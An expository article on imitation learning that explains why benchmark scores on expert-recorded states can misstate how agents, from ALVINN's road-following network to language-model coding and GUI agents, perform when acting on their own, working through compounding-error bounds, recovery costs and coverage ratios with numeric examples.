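# When benchmark scores on training-like states predict the deployed performance of AI agents

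## The states a test scores and the states an agent meets

In machine learning, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its situation and picks an action, which helps determine the situation it faces next. Examples include robots, self-driving cars, and language models that operate a browser or repair software. Developers train many agents to reproduce the recorded choices of a skilled person or a stronger model, then test them on recordings held out from training. An agent that scores well on this test may still perform poorly when it acts by itself. Imitation learning, the study of how machines learn from demonstrations, has a theory of this gap, which people who build such systems have known about since the late 1980s.

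The theory needs a few terms. The *state* is the agent's situation at one moment, and a *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. The *expert* is the person or model whose behaviour the agent copies. *Behaviour cloning* means training a policy by ordinary supervised learning to predict the expert's action in the *recorded states*, those that the expert visited. The *horizon*, T, is the number of steps in one run of the task. In the set-up of Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, every step has a cost between 0 and 1, and the total cost J of a policy π adds up the expected costs of a whole run:

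J(π) = T × (average cost per step, over the states that π itself reaches)

The developer often does not know the true costs and measures agreement with the expert instead. *Held-out error*, ε, is the share of recorded states, not used in training, on which the agent's action differs from the expert's. *Own-state error* is the same share on the agent's *own states*, the ones it reaches when acting by itself. If each disagreement with the expert has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, J(π) is exactly T times the own-state error. The held-out error that the developer measures therefore differs from the own-state error only in which states are averaged over.

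### When an action changes the next input

The usual argument for held-out tests comes from problems in which the predictor does not influence its later inputs. If a machine that reads postcodes mistakes a 7 for a 1, the error does not change which envelope comes next. Training, test and future envelopes are independent draws from one population (independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.), so the error rate on a large held-out sample is close to the error rate in use. An agent's policy breaks this assumption, as Ross and colleagues point out, because its predictions affect the observations that follow.

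*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a car that learns from a human driver when to accelerate and when to brake. A human who is braking at one moment is nearly always still braking at the next, so the car learns to use its own previous action as a cue. If it then brakes once by mistake, its next input combines an open road with the brake already applied, which the human driver never produced. The car follows the cue and brakes again, and its training includes no examples of how to recover.

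An example with invented numbers shows how large the gap between the two error rates can be. Suppose a human drives ten routes of 100 steps each, and one route contains, at step 20, a shadow that the trained car mistakes for a reason to stop. A test that replays the 1,000 recorded states finds one wrong action, a held-out error of 0.1%. The next state in the test still comes from the human's drive, in which the car kept moving. When the car drives the same ten routes itself, it makes no mistakes on nine of them. On the tenth it brakes at step 20 and keeps braking to the end, which makes 81 wrong actions and an own-state error of 8.1%. Testing on more recordings of human driving would only make the 0.1% estimate more precise.

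*Covariate shift* occurs when the distribution of inputs changes but the correct answer to each input stays the same. For example, a car stopped on an open road should accelerate both during the test and afterwards, but the recordings contain no car in that situation. When the agent's own earlier actions cause the change, it is *agent-caused shift*, which Spencer and colleagues call feedback-driven.

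### Three tests of a road-following network

Dean Pomerleau encountered the problem at Carnegie Mellon University while building a neural network to steer a modified Chevrolet van. He trained the first version on 1,200 computer-generated road images, each paired with the correct steering direction, and hoped to train later versions on camera images taken while a person drove. Pomerleau (1989) noted in *ALVINN* that examples of accurate driving would not be enough, because the network also had to see how to return to the centre of the road after a mistake. He explained in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that the person keeps to the centre, so the recordings never show the van out of line, but the network will sometimes stray.

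Pomerleau used software to generate the missing states. It shifted and rotated each camera image into 14 more views, as if the van were up to 1.25 metres to one side or pointed up to six degrees off course, and a simple steering model supplied the direction that would bring the van back. This worked because he knew the camera's position and could calculate the correct steering for states that no driver had visited, which is possible in few other tasks.

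The 1989 report also contains three evaluations of a single network, which serve as a useful model for what follows. On new artificial images, the network's output was within two units of the correct direction, on a 45-unit scale, about 90% of the time. In a simulated drive, where the road image scrolled as the vehicle moved, the network drove several miles without leaving the road. Pomerleau considered this test more informative than the first. The network then drove the real van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus, at half a metre per second in sunny autumn weather.

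The vehicle did not crash within seconds, although someone who saw only the first figure might have expected it to, since one answer in ten was off by more than two units. It probably stayed on the road because the image generator varied the vehicle's position relative to the road centre. The training images therefore included off-centre views, and the network could correct an error from one step at the next.

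The three evaluations correspond to three measurements that people often report under the one word "performance".

| Measurement | Whose states | What receives a grade | Shift it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-scored test (open-loop, offline) | The expert's | Single actions | Agent-caused and external |
| Full-run test (closed-loop, online) | The agent's own, on familiar tasks | The finished run | External |
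| Deployment | The agent's own, on whatever turns up | The actual result | None |

A full-run test includes agent-caused shift, which a step-scored test leaves out. Deployment adds *external shift*, meaning changes in tasks, tools, users or dynamics that the agent did not cause.

Pomerleau also gives an early example of external shift. He trained a network to drive in one direction along a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on its right. It drove well in that direction but swerved from side to side in the other. He examined its internal units and found that it had only weak detectors for the road and steered mostly by the ditch, which was now on the left. A full-run test in the original direction would have missed this problem. Pomerleau describes a simpler case in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, where a network trained on gently curved artificial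 roads had trouble with a sharp bend on a real road.

The two kinds of shift can make each other worse. The ditch was an external shift, but each swerve then put the van at an angle that the next steering command had to deal with. Agent-caused shift doesn't change the right action in any state, so an expert can in principle close the gap by labeling the new states. External shift sometimes does change the right action. If the van's brakes are worn, the right response to the same image may be to brake now instead of in two seconds, and an agent trained on old recordings learns to brake too late.

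### The same terms for language-model agents

For a language model that works through a task by calling tools, the state is everything in its context. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, write the state at turn t as the task prompt together with all earlier actions and all earlier observations. An action may include written reasoning as well as a tool call. The environment returns an observation, the context grows by both, and the run ends when the agent issues a finish command or uses up its turns. A checker then marks the whole run as success or failure. (This fits the cost notation if every step but the last is free and the last costs 1 for a failure.)

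A recorded state is a prefix, the opening stretch of a logged run. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) treat each training example as such a prefix plus the expert's next turn. They also note that an agent can leave the recorded states in two ways. It can change the environment, for example by editing the wrong file and later having to work in a codebase that the expert never produced. It can also change its context, which includes its own reasoning and tool calls, so a model that searches in another order or explains itself differently has left the recorded states even if the code is untouched.

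Lauffer and colleagues tried to measure how far a student model's contexts drift from those of the expert it learned from. They took two models, of 7 and 32 billion parameters, that had learned by behaviour cloning from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model and the expert attempted ten software problems, with 50 runs per model, and the context at every turn was converted into a vector of 4,096 numbers. The distance between the students' vectors and the expert's dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose steeply until turn 30 and then rose more slowly. Ten problems are not many, and the distance comes from fitting a bell-shaped distribution in 4,096 dimensions to ten runs at a time, so its absolute size means little. The trend is more believable, because the distances between the expert's own runs stayed low under the same procedure. However, the distance is between inputs, and an agent can still act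 correctly in contexts far from the recorded ones.

Li and colleagues come closer to measuring own-state error. They ran a 4-billion-parameter student on 100 software tasks and measured how far its word-by-word probabilities diverged from its teacher's in the contexts the student itself reached. As the student trained on the teacher's runs, the divergence fell from roughly 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126. They attribute the rise to covariate shift, but ordinary overfitting could also cause it, and telling the two apart would require the same measurement on the teacher's contexts.

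Some benchmarks for these agents score single steps, and others score full runs. *Mind2Web* (2023) is the typical step-scored test for web agents. The model receives the page and the correct history of actions so far, chooses an element and an operation, and is scored on that step alone. Mind2Web also reports a success rate for whole tasks, which counts a task as solved if every separate step was right, each with the correct history supplied. This rate is easy to mistake for a full-run result, but the agent never meets the consequences of its own choices. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) describes the same procedure for phone apps, with the history rebuilt from the reference run at every step.

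The typical coding benchmark is a full-run test. SWE-bench gives an agent a codebase and a real GitHub issue. The agent searches, edits and runs commands as it likes, with no reference run, and unit tests grade its final patch. The score therefore includes any harm the agent's early mistakes did to its later turns, but it doesn't show how the agent would perform under external shift, such as with other repositories, other tools or people who describe their bugs badly. WebArena and AndroidWorld also test full runs, on websites and phones respectively. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) points out that a final grade shows whether the agent completed the task but not how reliably it did so.

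Step-scored tests remain in use because they take few resources to run and are repeatable. *Why Generate a Click?* (2026) reports results on about 6,000 recorded steps from a version of Mind2Web, alongside results from full runs on 174 WebArena tasks. Its recorded steps come from tasks, websites and subject areas absent from the training data, so a step-scored test can include considerable external shift but no agent-caused shift. The procedure also crops each page so that the correct element is in view, whereas an agent acting on its own may have scrolled past it.

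Some tests fall in between. For *ElderBench* (2026), annotators carried out the same phone task in several ways, and the benchmark merges their runs into a graph of screens and actions. An agent can switch from one annotator's path to another's and still succeed, but it can only visit states that an annotator has already reached.

### What a score can predict

A claim that one measurement "predicts" another can mean three things. It can be about the *level*, meaning that an agent that scores 90% on the test will succeed about 90% of the time in use. It can be about the *ranking*, meaning that whichever of two agents scores higher will also do better in use. Or it can set only an *upper limit on the loss*, meaning that an agent with a given held-out error will have a total reward that falls below the expert's by at most a certain amount.

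A test can predict how agents rank without predicting their level of error. If every agent's own-state error were five times its held-out error, test scores would rank the agents perfectly but understate every agent's error. A test can also get each agent's level right to within three points and still not show which of two agents one point apart is better.

The theorems of imitation learning give only an upper limit on a cloned policy's extra cost. The best-known one, in Ross and colleagues' paper, sets the limit at T²ε, and the actual extra cost may be anywhere below it. An agent with a lower limit can still have a higher extra cost. Suppose agent A has half the held-out error of agent B, and a theorem limits A's extra cost to 20 and B's to 40. A's actual extra cost could be 18 and B's 5, so the agent with the better test score would perform worse. A limit can also be too high to be informative.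 Since no step costs more than 1, any limit above T holds for every policy.

A step-scored test can underestimate a language-model agent as well as overestimate it, because held-out error counts every disagreement with the recording as a mistake, even when the agent's action is valid. *MobiBench* (2025) reports an average of 2.95 valid actions per step in phone tasks. If every step had exactly three valid actions, an agent that picked among them at random would never go wrong but would have a held-out error of two thirds. *UItron* (2025) reports that the same model consistently did better in live environments than on recorded tasks, and attributes this to the fact that a live agent can recover from a bad step, whereas one failed step on a recording fails the task. A score on recorded states can be too high because it leaves out the bad states an agent gets itself into, or too low because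 it leaves out the agent's other valid routes and its chances to recover.

*GUI-Libra* (2026) combines both effects in a bound for agents that operate screens, and treats one-step matching as a potentially unreliable proxy for success in live runs. Because this result is also a bound, evidence about how often agents succeed in live runs, or how they rank, has to come from running the same agents through both kinds of test and comparing the results.

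## How errors on recorded states grow over a long run

The limit of T²ε goes back to Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, who showed that mistakes can compound, so that the limit on a cloned policy's extra cost grows with the square of the horizon. In the version that Ross and colleagues give, with costs between 0 and 1 per step and a held-out error of ε,

J(agent) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

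The inequality holds for any costs in that range, so the developer doesn't need to know the actual costs. Spencer and colleagues restate the theorem with ε averaged over the agent's own states. That version is also true, but a step-scored test doesn't measure this average.

The car that stopped for a shadow made 8.1 wrong steps per drive, below the limit of 10.

### Up to the first disagreement

The proof is short if the agent and the expert are both deterministic, meaning that each has one fixed action for every state. Suppose they start in the same state and the environment responds identically whenever they act identically. As long as they choose the same actions, they pass through the same states and incur the same losses. Their runs can diverge only after they choose different actions, and the expert also reaches the state where they first do so. The agent's first mistake therefore always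 happens in the kind of state that a step-scored test covers.

Write ε₁ for the share of recorded states at step 1 on which the agent disagrees with the expert, ε₂ for the share at step 2, and so on. These shares average ε over the run, so they add up to Tε. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances (the union bound), which gives

P(any disagreement in a run) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T = Tε

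The held-out error doesn't measure what the agent does after its first mistake. In the worst case, the agent incurs a loss of 1 at every remaining step where the expert would have incurred 0, so the extra loss is at most T. The chance of a mistake during the run is at most Tε, so the expected extra loss is at most T²ε. T appears twice because the first mistake can happen at any of T steps and can affect up to T steps.

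This calculation can overestimate the total loss in two ways. A disagreement at step 80 of 100 can affect only the last 21 steps, and the union bound counts a run with three disagreements three times. In his 2018 Heidelberg University lecture *Behavioral Cloning*, Sokolov accounts for when the mistake occurs. At each step, he separates the runs that are still free of mistakes from the rest and assigns the rest the maximum loss of 1. If the error ε is the same at every step, his sum is εT(T+1)/2, about half the usual bound, before he rounds it up to T²ε.

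Janson (2024), in *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning*, a Harvard lecture, derives the same limit in a different way. At each step of the expert's run, he considers how much the agent would gain by taking the expert's action once and then continuing on its own. By the performance difference lemma, a standard identity in reinforcement learning, these gains add up to the difference between the expert's total reward and the agent's. The gain is zero where the two agree and at most T where they differ. An average expert run contains Tε steps where they differ, so the expected difference in reward is at most T²ε. Within this limit, the actual loss depends on how well the agent continues after a wrong action, and the recorded states contain no examples of that.

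### One hundred steps at half a percent

Suppose an agent has a held-out error of 0.5% on a 100-step task, and that its chance of disagreeing with the expert is 0.5% at each step of an expert's run, whatever happened earlier. If the loss is the number of wrong steps, the theorem says it is at most 100² × 0.005 = 50.

If a mistake has no effect on later states, the agent makes an average of 0.5 mistakes per 100-step run. If the first mistake makes every later step wrong too, the average rises to about 22 wrong steps per run. This is the sum, over the 100 steps, of the chance that the agent has already gone wrong by step t, which is 1 − 0.995ᵗ. The agent completes all 100 steps without a mistake in 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%, of its runs. The table repeats the calculation for other horizons with the same held-out error.

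| Horizon T | Wrong steps if mistakes are harmless (Tε) | Wrong steps if the first mistake is permanent | Limit (T²ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 5.9 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 21.5 | 50 |
| 200 | 1 | 74 | 200 |
| 400 | 2 | 228 | 800 |

When mistakes are permanent, a run of 100 steps has about 80 times as many wrong steps as a run of 10. This is called compounding error. The growth slows in longer runs, and going from 200 to 400 steps only triples the number of wrong steps, because by then most runs have already failed and each further step can add at most one wrong step.

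The limit in the last column can exceed the number of steps in the run. At 200 steps the two are equal, and at 400 steps the limit is 800 mistakes, twice as many as an agent could make. T²ε is below T only when T is below 1/ε. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about tasks of 200 steps or more for an agent that errs on one recorded state in 200. For a task of 1,000 steps, it gives a limit below 1,000 mistakes only if the held-out error is below 0.1%.

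### Tasks in which the loss reaches the limit

Some tasks reach the factor T², so it is not just the result of a loose derivation. Ross and Bagnell constructed one such task with three states, which Sokolov sets out in full. It works like a road junction where every run begins. The expert always turns left and then stays on the left-hand road for the remaining T − 1 steps. The agent turns left with probability 1 − εT and right otherwise. On the left-hand road it acts as the expert would, and on the right-hand road it takes the wrong action at every step.

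One in every T recorded states is the junction, and the agent errs there with probability εT (so εT must be at most 1). Its held-out error is therefore εT × 1/T = ε. If a run has 100 steps and the held-out error is 0.5%, the agent takes the wrong road in half of its runs and loses all 100 steps each time. Its average loss is 50, exactly the limit. This agent chooses at random, but a deterministic one would have the same average loss if the junction came in two equally common forms and it misread one of them.

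If the expert also has costs, Ross and colleagues give the agent's total as (1 − εT) × J(expert) + T²ε, so the extra cost is slightly below the limit of T²ε. Janson's version of the task pays a reward of 1 at every step on the correct road and nothing at the junction. Only T − 1 steps therefore have a reward to lose, and the agent loses εT(T − 1), or 49.5 when T = 100 and ε = 0.005.

A more natural example comes from Kääriäinen, who studied programs that label the items in a sequence one after another. Such a program uses its previous label as a clue to the next. In training and in a step-scored test that previous label is the correct one, an arrangement that people who train language models call teacher forcing. In use it is whatever the program itself produced. In Sokolov's simplified account all the correct labels in a sequence are the same, the program gets the first one right, and afterwards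 it repeats its previous label except for a slip with probability ε. A correct label is therefore usually followed by another correct one, and a wrong label by another wrong one. The chance of a wrong label after t steps is (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵗ)/2, and the expected number of wrong labels over the sequence is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2

For 100 steps at a slip rate of 0.5%, the formula gives about 18.6 mistakes. This is a little lower than if mistakes were permanent, because a second slip corrects the label. By step 100 the program's label is wrong about 32% of the time, compared with 0.5% in a test that supplies the correct previous label. For small ε the formula is close to εT(T+1)/2, so the number of mistakes again grows with the square of the run's length. The total is well below the limit of 50, but the program is a much more ordinary example than the junction. It copies its previous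 label, much like the car that learned to brake because it was already braking.

The course notes *COMS 6998-4 Fall 2017* (2017) describe a related case in which the learner keeps failing even though it has the right rule. The rule combines earlier values with XOR, which returns 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. One mistake gives the rule a wrong input, and its outputs are wrong from then on. Only another mistake would correct them, and the expert never made one for the learner to copy. The extra error is again of order T².

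### Discounting, and experts who vary their choices

Some tasks have no fixed end. Researchers then usually discount the future, so that a reward k steps ahead has the weight γᵏ, where γ is a number just below 1. The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which serves as the effective horizon. For γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps. For rewards between −R and R, Xu, Li and Yu (2019), in *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning*, proved that

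|V(agent) − V(expert)| ≤ 2R/(1 − γ)² × D

where V is the expected discounted reward. D is the average, over the expert's states, of the total variation between the two policies, which is half the sum of the differences between their action probabilities. For deterministic policies it is 1 where they disagree and 0 where they agree, so D is simply ε. (The average gives early steps more weight than late ones, so a test that weights all recorded steps equally estimates a slightly different number.)

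Their proof derives the two factors of 1/(1 − γ) separately. How often the agent visits each state differs from the expert's frequencies by at most γ/(1 − γ) times D, and adding the difference in actions raises this limit to D/(1 − γ). The second factor comes from summing rewards over the effective horizon. With γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.5%, the limit on the loss is 100R. The largest possible loss is 200R, the gap between a policy that always earns R and one that always earns −R. The limit is therefore half of the largest possible loss, the same proportion as the earlier 50 steps out of 100.

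Developers usually train and monitor a cloned policy with a likelihood measure instead of a count of disagreements. Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, therefore give a limit in terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which measures how much probability the agent moves away from the actions the expert would take. If the average KL on the expert's states is at most κ, the gap in discounted reward is at most 2√2 × R√κ/(1 − γ)². The square root makes this limit much larger when κ is small. For κ = 0.005 and γ = 0.99 the limit is 2,000R, ten times the largest conceivable gap. The root is needed because the KL between two similar policies shrinks roughly with the square of the difference between them, so policies with a tiny KL can still behave noticeably differently. If the expert is deterministic, the root is unnecessary, because the KL in a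 state is then −ln p, where p is the probability that the agent gives to the expert's action, and −ln p is never smaller than the chance of disagreement, 1 − p. Xu and colleagues conclude from a three-state task much like the junction that the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is unavoidable in the worst case.

A square root also appears in Syed and Schapire's earlier result, in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*. They worked at the same time as Ross and Bagnell but allowed the expert to choose randomly among actions. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and R, that the agent is deterministic, and that at every step, not just on average, its action differs from the expert's recorded one with probability at most ε. Under these conditions, the agent's loss is at most 2√ε × T²R. To show this, they divide the states into those where the expert nearly always takes the agent's action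 and those where it does not. A stricter definition of "nearly always" reduces the loss in the first group but leaves more states in the second, and the square root comes from choosing the definition that best balances these effects.

For 100 steps at 0.5%, their limit on the loss is about 1,414R, although a run can earn no more than 100R. The simpler argument gives a lower limit under the same conditions. At each step of an expert's run, the recorded action differs from the agent's with probability at most ε. The whole run therefore matches the agent's choices with probability at least 1 − Tε, and when it does, the agent would have produced the same run. The loss is therefore at most T²εR, or 50R, even if the expert chooses at random.

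An expert whose choices vary causes a different difficulty. Syed and Schapire describe an expert who tosses a coin between two equally good actions in every state. No deterministic agent can get its held-out error below 50%, yet an agent that always picks the same one of the two performs as well as the expert. For experts who are close to optimal, they give a separate bound on the loss, 4εT³R plus the expert's own shortfall from the best possible policy. The first term is proportional to ε, but its factor of T³ makes this bound always weaker than T²εR, and neither bound is useful when ε is one half.

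### What the proof relies on

Each step of the derivation depends on a condition that the developer cannot verify from the held-out error and has to check separately.

| Assumption | Where the proof uses it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Starting states and dynamics are the same in test and use | The two runs stay together until a disagreement | With worn brakes, the same action has a different result |
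| The policy is the same in test and use | ε describes the agent that actually runs | The test takes the model's most likely action, but the deployed model samples |
| Each step costs between 0 and 1 | A mistake adds at most T | One command deletes a customer's database |
| Every disagreement counts as an error | No run separates without adding to ε | The grader accepts another valid action |
| The held-out sample is large enough | The measured share is close to ε | The recordings cover only ten runs |

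The condition on costs is the easiest to adjust. If a single step can cost up to c, the limit becomes cT²ε. If a checker only marks the finished run as a success or failure, as in most tests of coding agents, a disagreement adds at most 1 to the total cost, however early it occurs. The agent's failure rate then exceeds the expert's by at most Tε, which is 50 percentage points for 100 steps with ε = 0.5%. Costs may have no finite cap in physical systems where small deviations grow exponentially.

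Counting disagreements is more awkward when a task has several good answers. A strict count includes harmless differences, so for the agent that picked at random among three valid phone actions, T²ε exceeds T as soon as a task has two steps. A lenient grader, who accepts any valid action, gives a more sensible score, but the proof no longer holds. The agent can take an accepted action, reach a screen the expert never visited, and make its first counted mistake there, where no recording could have revealed it. Ross and colleagues allow other measures of error only if they are never smaller than disagreement, and the error under lenient grading is smaller.

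The amount of held-out data is also easy to overestimate, because the states within one run are not independent of each other. When Syed and Schapire treat recorded examples as independent, they mean examples of the same step taken from different runs. Suppose an agent agrees with the expert on all 1,000 states of ten recorded 100-step runs. This is weaker evidence of a near-zero error than the number of states suggests, because an agent that disagrees with the expert somewhere in 26% of runs would still complete ten runs without a disagreement about 5% of the time. At the 95% confidence level, we can therefore only conclude that the loss is at most 26 steps out of 100. Lowering that limit to one step takes about 300 runs without a disagreement.

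More data can only determine how large ε is. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto attribute the steering errors in Ross and Bagnell's experiments to covariate shift. They rule out overfitting because the error on held-out data was close to the error on the training data, and an overly simple model because even a linear policy could drive well.

### Why the limit is not a forecast

In the junction task, agents with the same held-out error can differ widely in how often they disagree with the expert. Suppose a second agent also takes the wrong road in half of its runs, but then acts on that road exactly as the expert would. No recorded state lies on the wrong road, so both agents have a held-out error of 0.5% and the same limit of 50. On average, the first agent disagrees with the expert on 50 steps per run, compared with half a step for the second.

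The same 0.5% held-out error can also come from different patterns of first mistakes. If an agent disagrees with the expert at every step of one run in 200 and never in the others, it can lose at most 100 steps in that run, an average of half a step per run. An agent that errs only at the last step, in half of its runs, also loses at most half a step on average. The average loss can reach 50 steps only if the mistakes come early and in separate runs.

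A developer can measure this pattern with the recordings already used in the step-scored test. For each recorded run, the developer counts the steps from the agent's first disagreement with the expert to the end, counting zero if there is none, and then averages the counts across runs. With enough runs, and under the conditions in the table, this average is an upper limit on the extra cost and never exceeds T²ε. For the car and the shadow it is 8.1 steps per drive, exactly what the car lost. For an agent with an even 0.5% chance of error over 100 steps it is 21.5. But this tighter limit still treats every step after the first disagreement as lost. Whether the agent with the even error rate loses 21.5 steps or only 0.5 depends on its recovery cost, which is the most that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately, and on how often it acts correctly in states that the expert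 never reached.

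## Recovery from mistakes and coverage of the agent's own states

Most tasks allow more recovery from mistakes than the T²ε limit assumes. A driver who drifts towards the kerb can steer back, and a programmer who edits the wrong file can undo the edit. Ross and colleagues prove another limit that accounts for recovery and grows with T instead of T², as long as mistakes are easy to correct. Calculating this limit requires the own-state error, which a step-scored test doesn't measure.

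### The price of a single action

The proof compares runs that the agent begins and the expert finishes. Let J_k be the expected total cost when the agent takes the first k steps and the expert takes the rest. J₀ is then the cost of the expert's runs and J_T the cost of the agent's. The difference between them is the sum of the changes from each handover point to the next:

J(agent) − J(expert) = (J₁ − J₀) + (J₂ − J₁) + … + (J_T − J_{T−1})

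J₁₉ and J₂₀ differ only in whether the expert or the agent takes step 20. In both cases the agent takes the first 19 steps, so step 20 starts from the same mix of the agent's own states, and the expert finishes the run. The change from J₁₉ to J₂₀ is therefore how much is lost when the agent takes that one step instead of the expert.

Write Q_t(s, a) for the expected cost from step t onwards if someone takes action a in state s and the expert acts from then on. Adding up the prices gives

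J(agent) − J(expert) = sum over all steps t of the average of Q_t(s, agent's action) − Q_t(s, expert's action), over the agent's own states at step t

This is the performance difference lemma, and it holds exactly for any agent and any costs. (Janson's proof of the T²ε limit used it the other way round, with the expert's states and the agent finishing each run.)

The recovery cost u is the most that any of these prices can be. A step on which agent and expert agree adds nothing, and a step on which they disagree adds at most u. The average at each step is therefore at most u times the share of disagreements at that step. With ε_own for the own-state error, the sum over T steps is

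J(agent) ≤ J(expert) + uTε_own

The size of u depends on the task. If the cost counts disagreements with the expert, u is 1, because an expert who takes over makes no further errors. If each step costs between 0 and 1, u can be as high as T, for instance when an agent deletes the only copy of a file it needs. Ross and colleagues point out that u doesn't grow with T if the expert returns to its usual states within a few steps. For example, if the effect of a mistake halves with every step the expert takes, the extra costs are at most 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, so u is no more than 2 in a run of any length.

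The lemma also handles valid alternatives better than a count of disagreements does. If a phone agent opens a menu with a different button and the expert could continue equally well from there, the lemma assigns that action a loss of zero. The theorem is cruder because it assigns a loss of u to every disagreement, so an agent with many harmless disagreements and a few harmful ones will do much better than the theorem's limit.

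### Cheap mistakes, made repeatedly

A small u limits the harm from each mistake but not how many mistakes the agent makes. For the car that stopped for a shadow, u was 1 because an expert who took over at any moment would have accelerated at once. With the car's own-state error of 8.1%, the formula gives 1 × 100 × 0.081 = 8.1 wrong steps per drive, which matches what the car lost. With the held-out error of 0.1%, it gives 0.1 wrong steps, which is too low by a factor of 81.

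Spencer and colleagues make the same point with a family of small tasks. In each task, one state has no penalty and every other state has a penalty of 1 per step. One action keeps the agent in the penalty-free state, and a different action returns it there from any other state. The expert never leaves the penalty-free state, so the recordings contain no example of the action that returns the agent to it.

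In the easiest version, the recovery action works in one step and u is 1. A cloned agent can still incur a loss of order T²ε because it never learned that action. In another version, recovery takes k steps, and an agent that also trains on the expert's corrections can keep its loss to order kTε. When recovery is impossible, no training method can improve on T²ε in the worst case.

### Two agents that change places

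A step-scored test can rank the worse of two agents higher because it doesn't measure whether an agent recovers from mistakes or how often it errs in the states it reaches on its own. Suppose agent A errs on 0.5% of recorded states and never recovers from its first mistake. Agent B errs on 2% of all states, whether or not the expert visits them, and each mistake sets it back three steps. A's error rate on the test is a quarter of B's.

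| Horizon T | Steps lost by A | Steps lost by B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.6 |
| 24 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 21.5 | 6 |
| 400 | 228 | 24 |

Over 100 steps, A loses about 22 and B about 6. The test ranks them correctly only for tasks of up to about 24 steps. On longer tasks, A loses more because its mistakes, though rarer, are permanent. A developer could detect this difference by starting both agents in slightly wrong states, such as a car near the edge of its lane, and checking whether they recover.

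### When the recordings include the agent's states

Experts sometimes make mistakes too, or start from awkward positions, so the recordings may contain some of the states that an agent reaches. The coverage ratio C measures how well the recordings cover the agent's states. If a state makes up 0.1% of the recordings and 0.4% of the agent's own states, its ratio is 4, and C is the largest ratio over all states.

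Let e(s) be the agent's chance of disagreeing with the expert in state s. The own-state error is the average of e(s) over the agent's states, which we can rewrite as an average over the expert's:

ε_own = Σ P_agent(s) × e(s) = Σ P_expert(s) × [P_agent(s) / P_expert(s)] × e(s) ≤ Cε

The inequality holds because no ratio in the brackets exceeds C. Substituting Cε for the own-state error in Ross and colleagues' limit gives TCuε. The earlier limit still applies to costs between 0 and 1, so Spencer and colleagues take the smaller of the two:

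J(agent) ≤ J(expert) + min(TCuε, T²ε)

For T = 100 steps and a held-out error of 0.5%, the limit falls from 50 to 2 when C = 4 and u = 1, but only to 20 when C = 4 and u = 10. Once Cu reaches T, as with C = 20 and u = 5, coverage no longer lowers the limit below 50.

A developer can't compute C from a step-scored test, because C depends on which states the agent visits. Even with data from the agent's runs, C is hard to estimate. Suppose the agent spends 1% of its time in a state that doesn't appear among 1,000 recorded expert states. If the expert visits that state once in 10,000 steps, the ratio of the agent's visit rate to the expert's is 100. If the expert never visits it, the ratio is infinite. A sample of 1,000 states is too small to distinguish these two cases.

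Language-model agents have a further difficulty, because their state is the whole context. The ratio of a context's frequency among the agent's own states to its frequency among the recorded expert states depends only on the actions taken, because the environment's replies to a given history are equally likely whoever is acting. To get this ratio, the agent's probability of taking each action so far is divided by the expert's, and the results are multiplied together. If the agent was twice as likely as the expert to take each of ten actions, the resulting context is 1,024 times as frequent among the agent's states as among the recorded ones.

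Spencer and colleagues use C to divide imitation problems into three regimes. In the *easy* regime, the agent can represent the expert's policy, so enough data can bring the held-out error close to zero, whatever C is. In the *Goldilocks* regime, some error always remains, but the expert occasionally visits every state that the agent reaches, so C is finite. In the *hard* regime, some error always remains and the agent reaches states that the expert never visits, so C is infinite. A loss of order T²ε is then unavoidable in the worst case unless the expert supplies answers for those states.

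They suspect that many practical problems belong to the Goldilocks regime. Their experiments don't test this, because plain cloning came close to the expert on most of the benchmarks they tried, which puts those benchmarks in the easy regime.

### Reweighting the recorded states

If the recordings cover the agent's states but in the wrong proportions, a developer can correct the proportions. Suppose a driving agent has a held-out error of 0.5%, made up as follows.

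| | Share of recorded states | Share of own states | Error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off track | 2% | 20% | 15% | 10 |
| On track | 98% | 80% | 0.2% | 0.82 |
| Average error | 0.5% | 3.2% | | |

Each type of state is weighted by its share of the agent's own states divided by its share of the recorded states. Counting each off-track error ten times and each on-track error 0.82 times raises the average error from 0.5% to 3.2%. The coverage ratio C is the largest weight, 10. With u = 1 and 100 steps, the reweighted error gives a limit of 3.2 lost steps. TCuε gives a limit of 5 because it applies the factor of 10 to every error.

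Statisticians call this density-ratio reweighting, or importance weighting. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) credits it to Shimodaira's work of 2000 and notes that much of the research since then assumes the ratio is either bounded or known exactly. To use the method on an agent, a developer needs recordings that include the expert's actions and a sample of the agent's own states. The expert doesn't have to label those states, but the developer still has to run the agent to collect them. If the developer can already grade those runs as successes or failures, a full-run test is simpler.

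The corrected figure is also less precise than one would expect from 1,000 recorded states, because only 20 of them are off track. The agent errs on about three of those 20, and one error more or less changes the estimate by a percentage point. If the 1,000 states are independent and the weights are exact, the estimate is about as precise as one from labelling 100 of the agent's own states directly. It is also biased if the expert strayed only a little from the track while the agent strays a long way, since "off track" then covers different states in the two samples.

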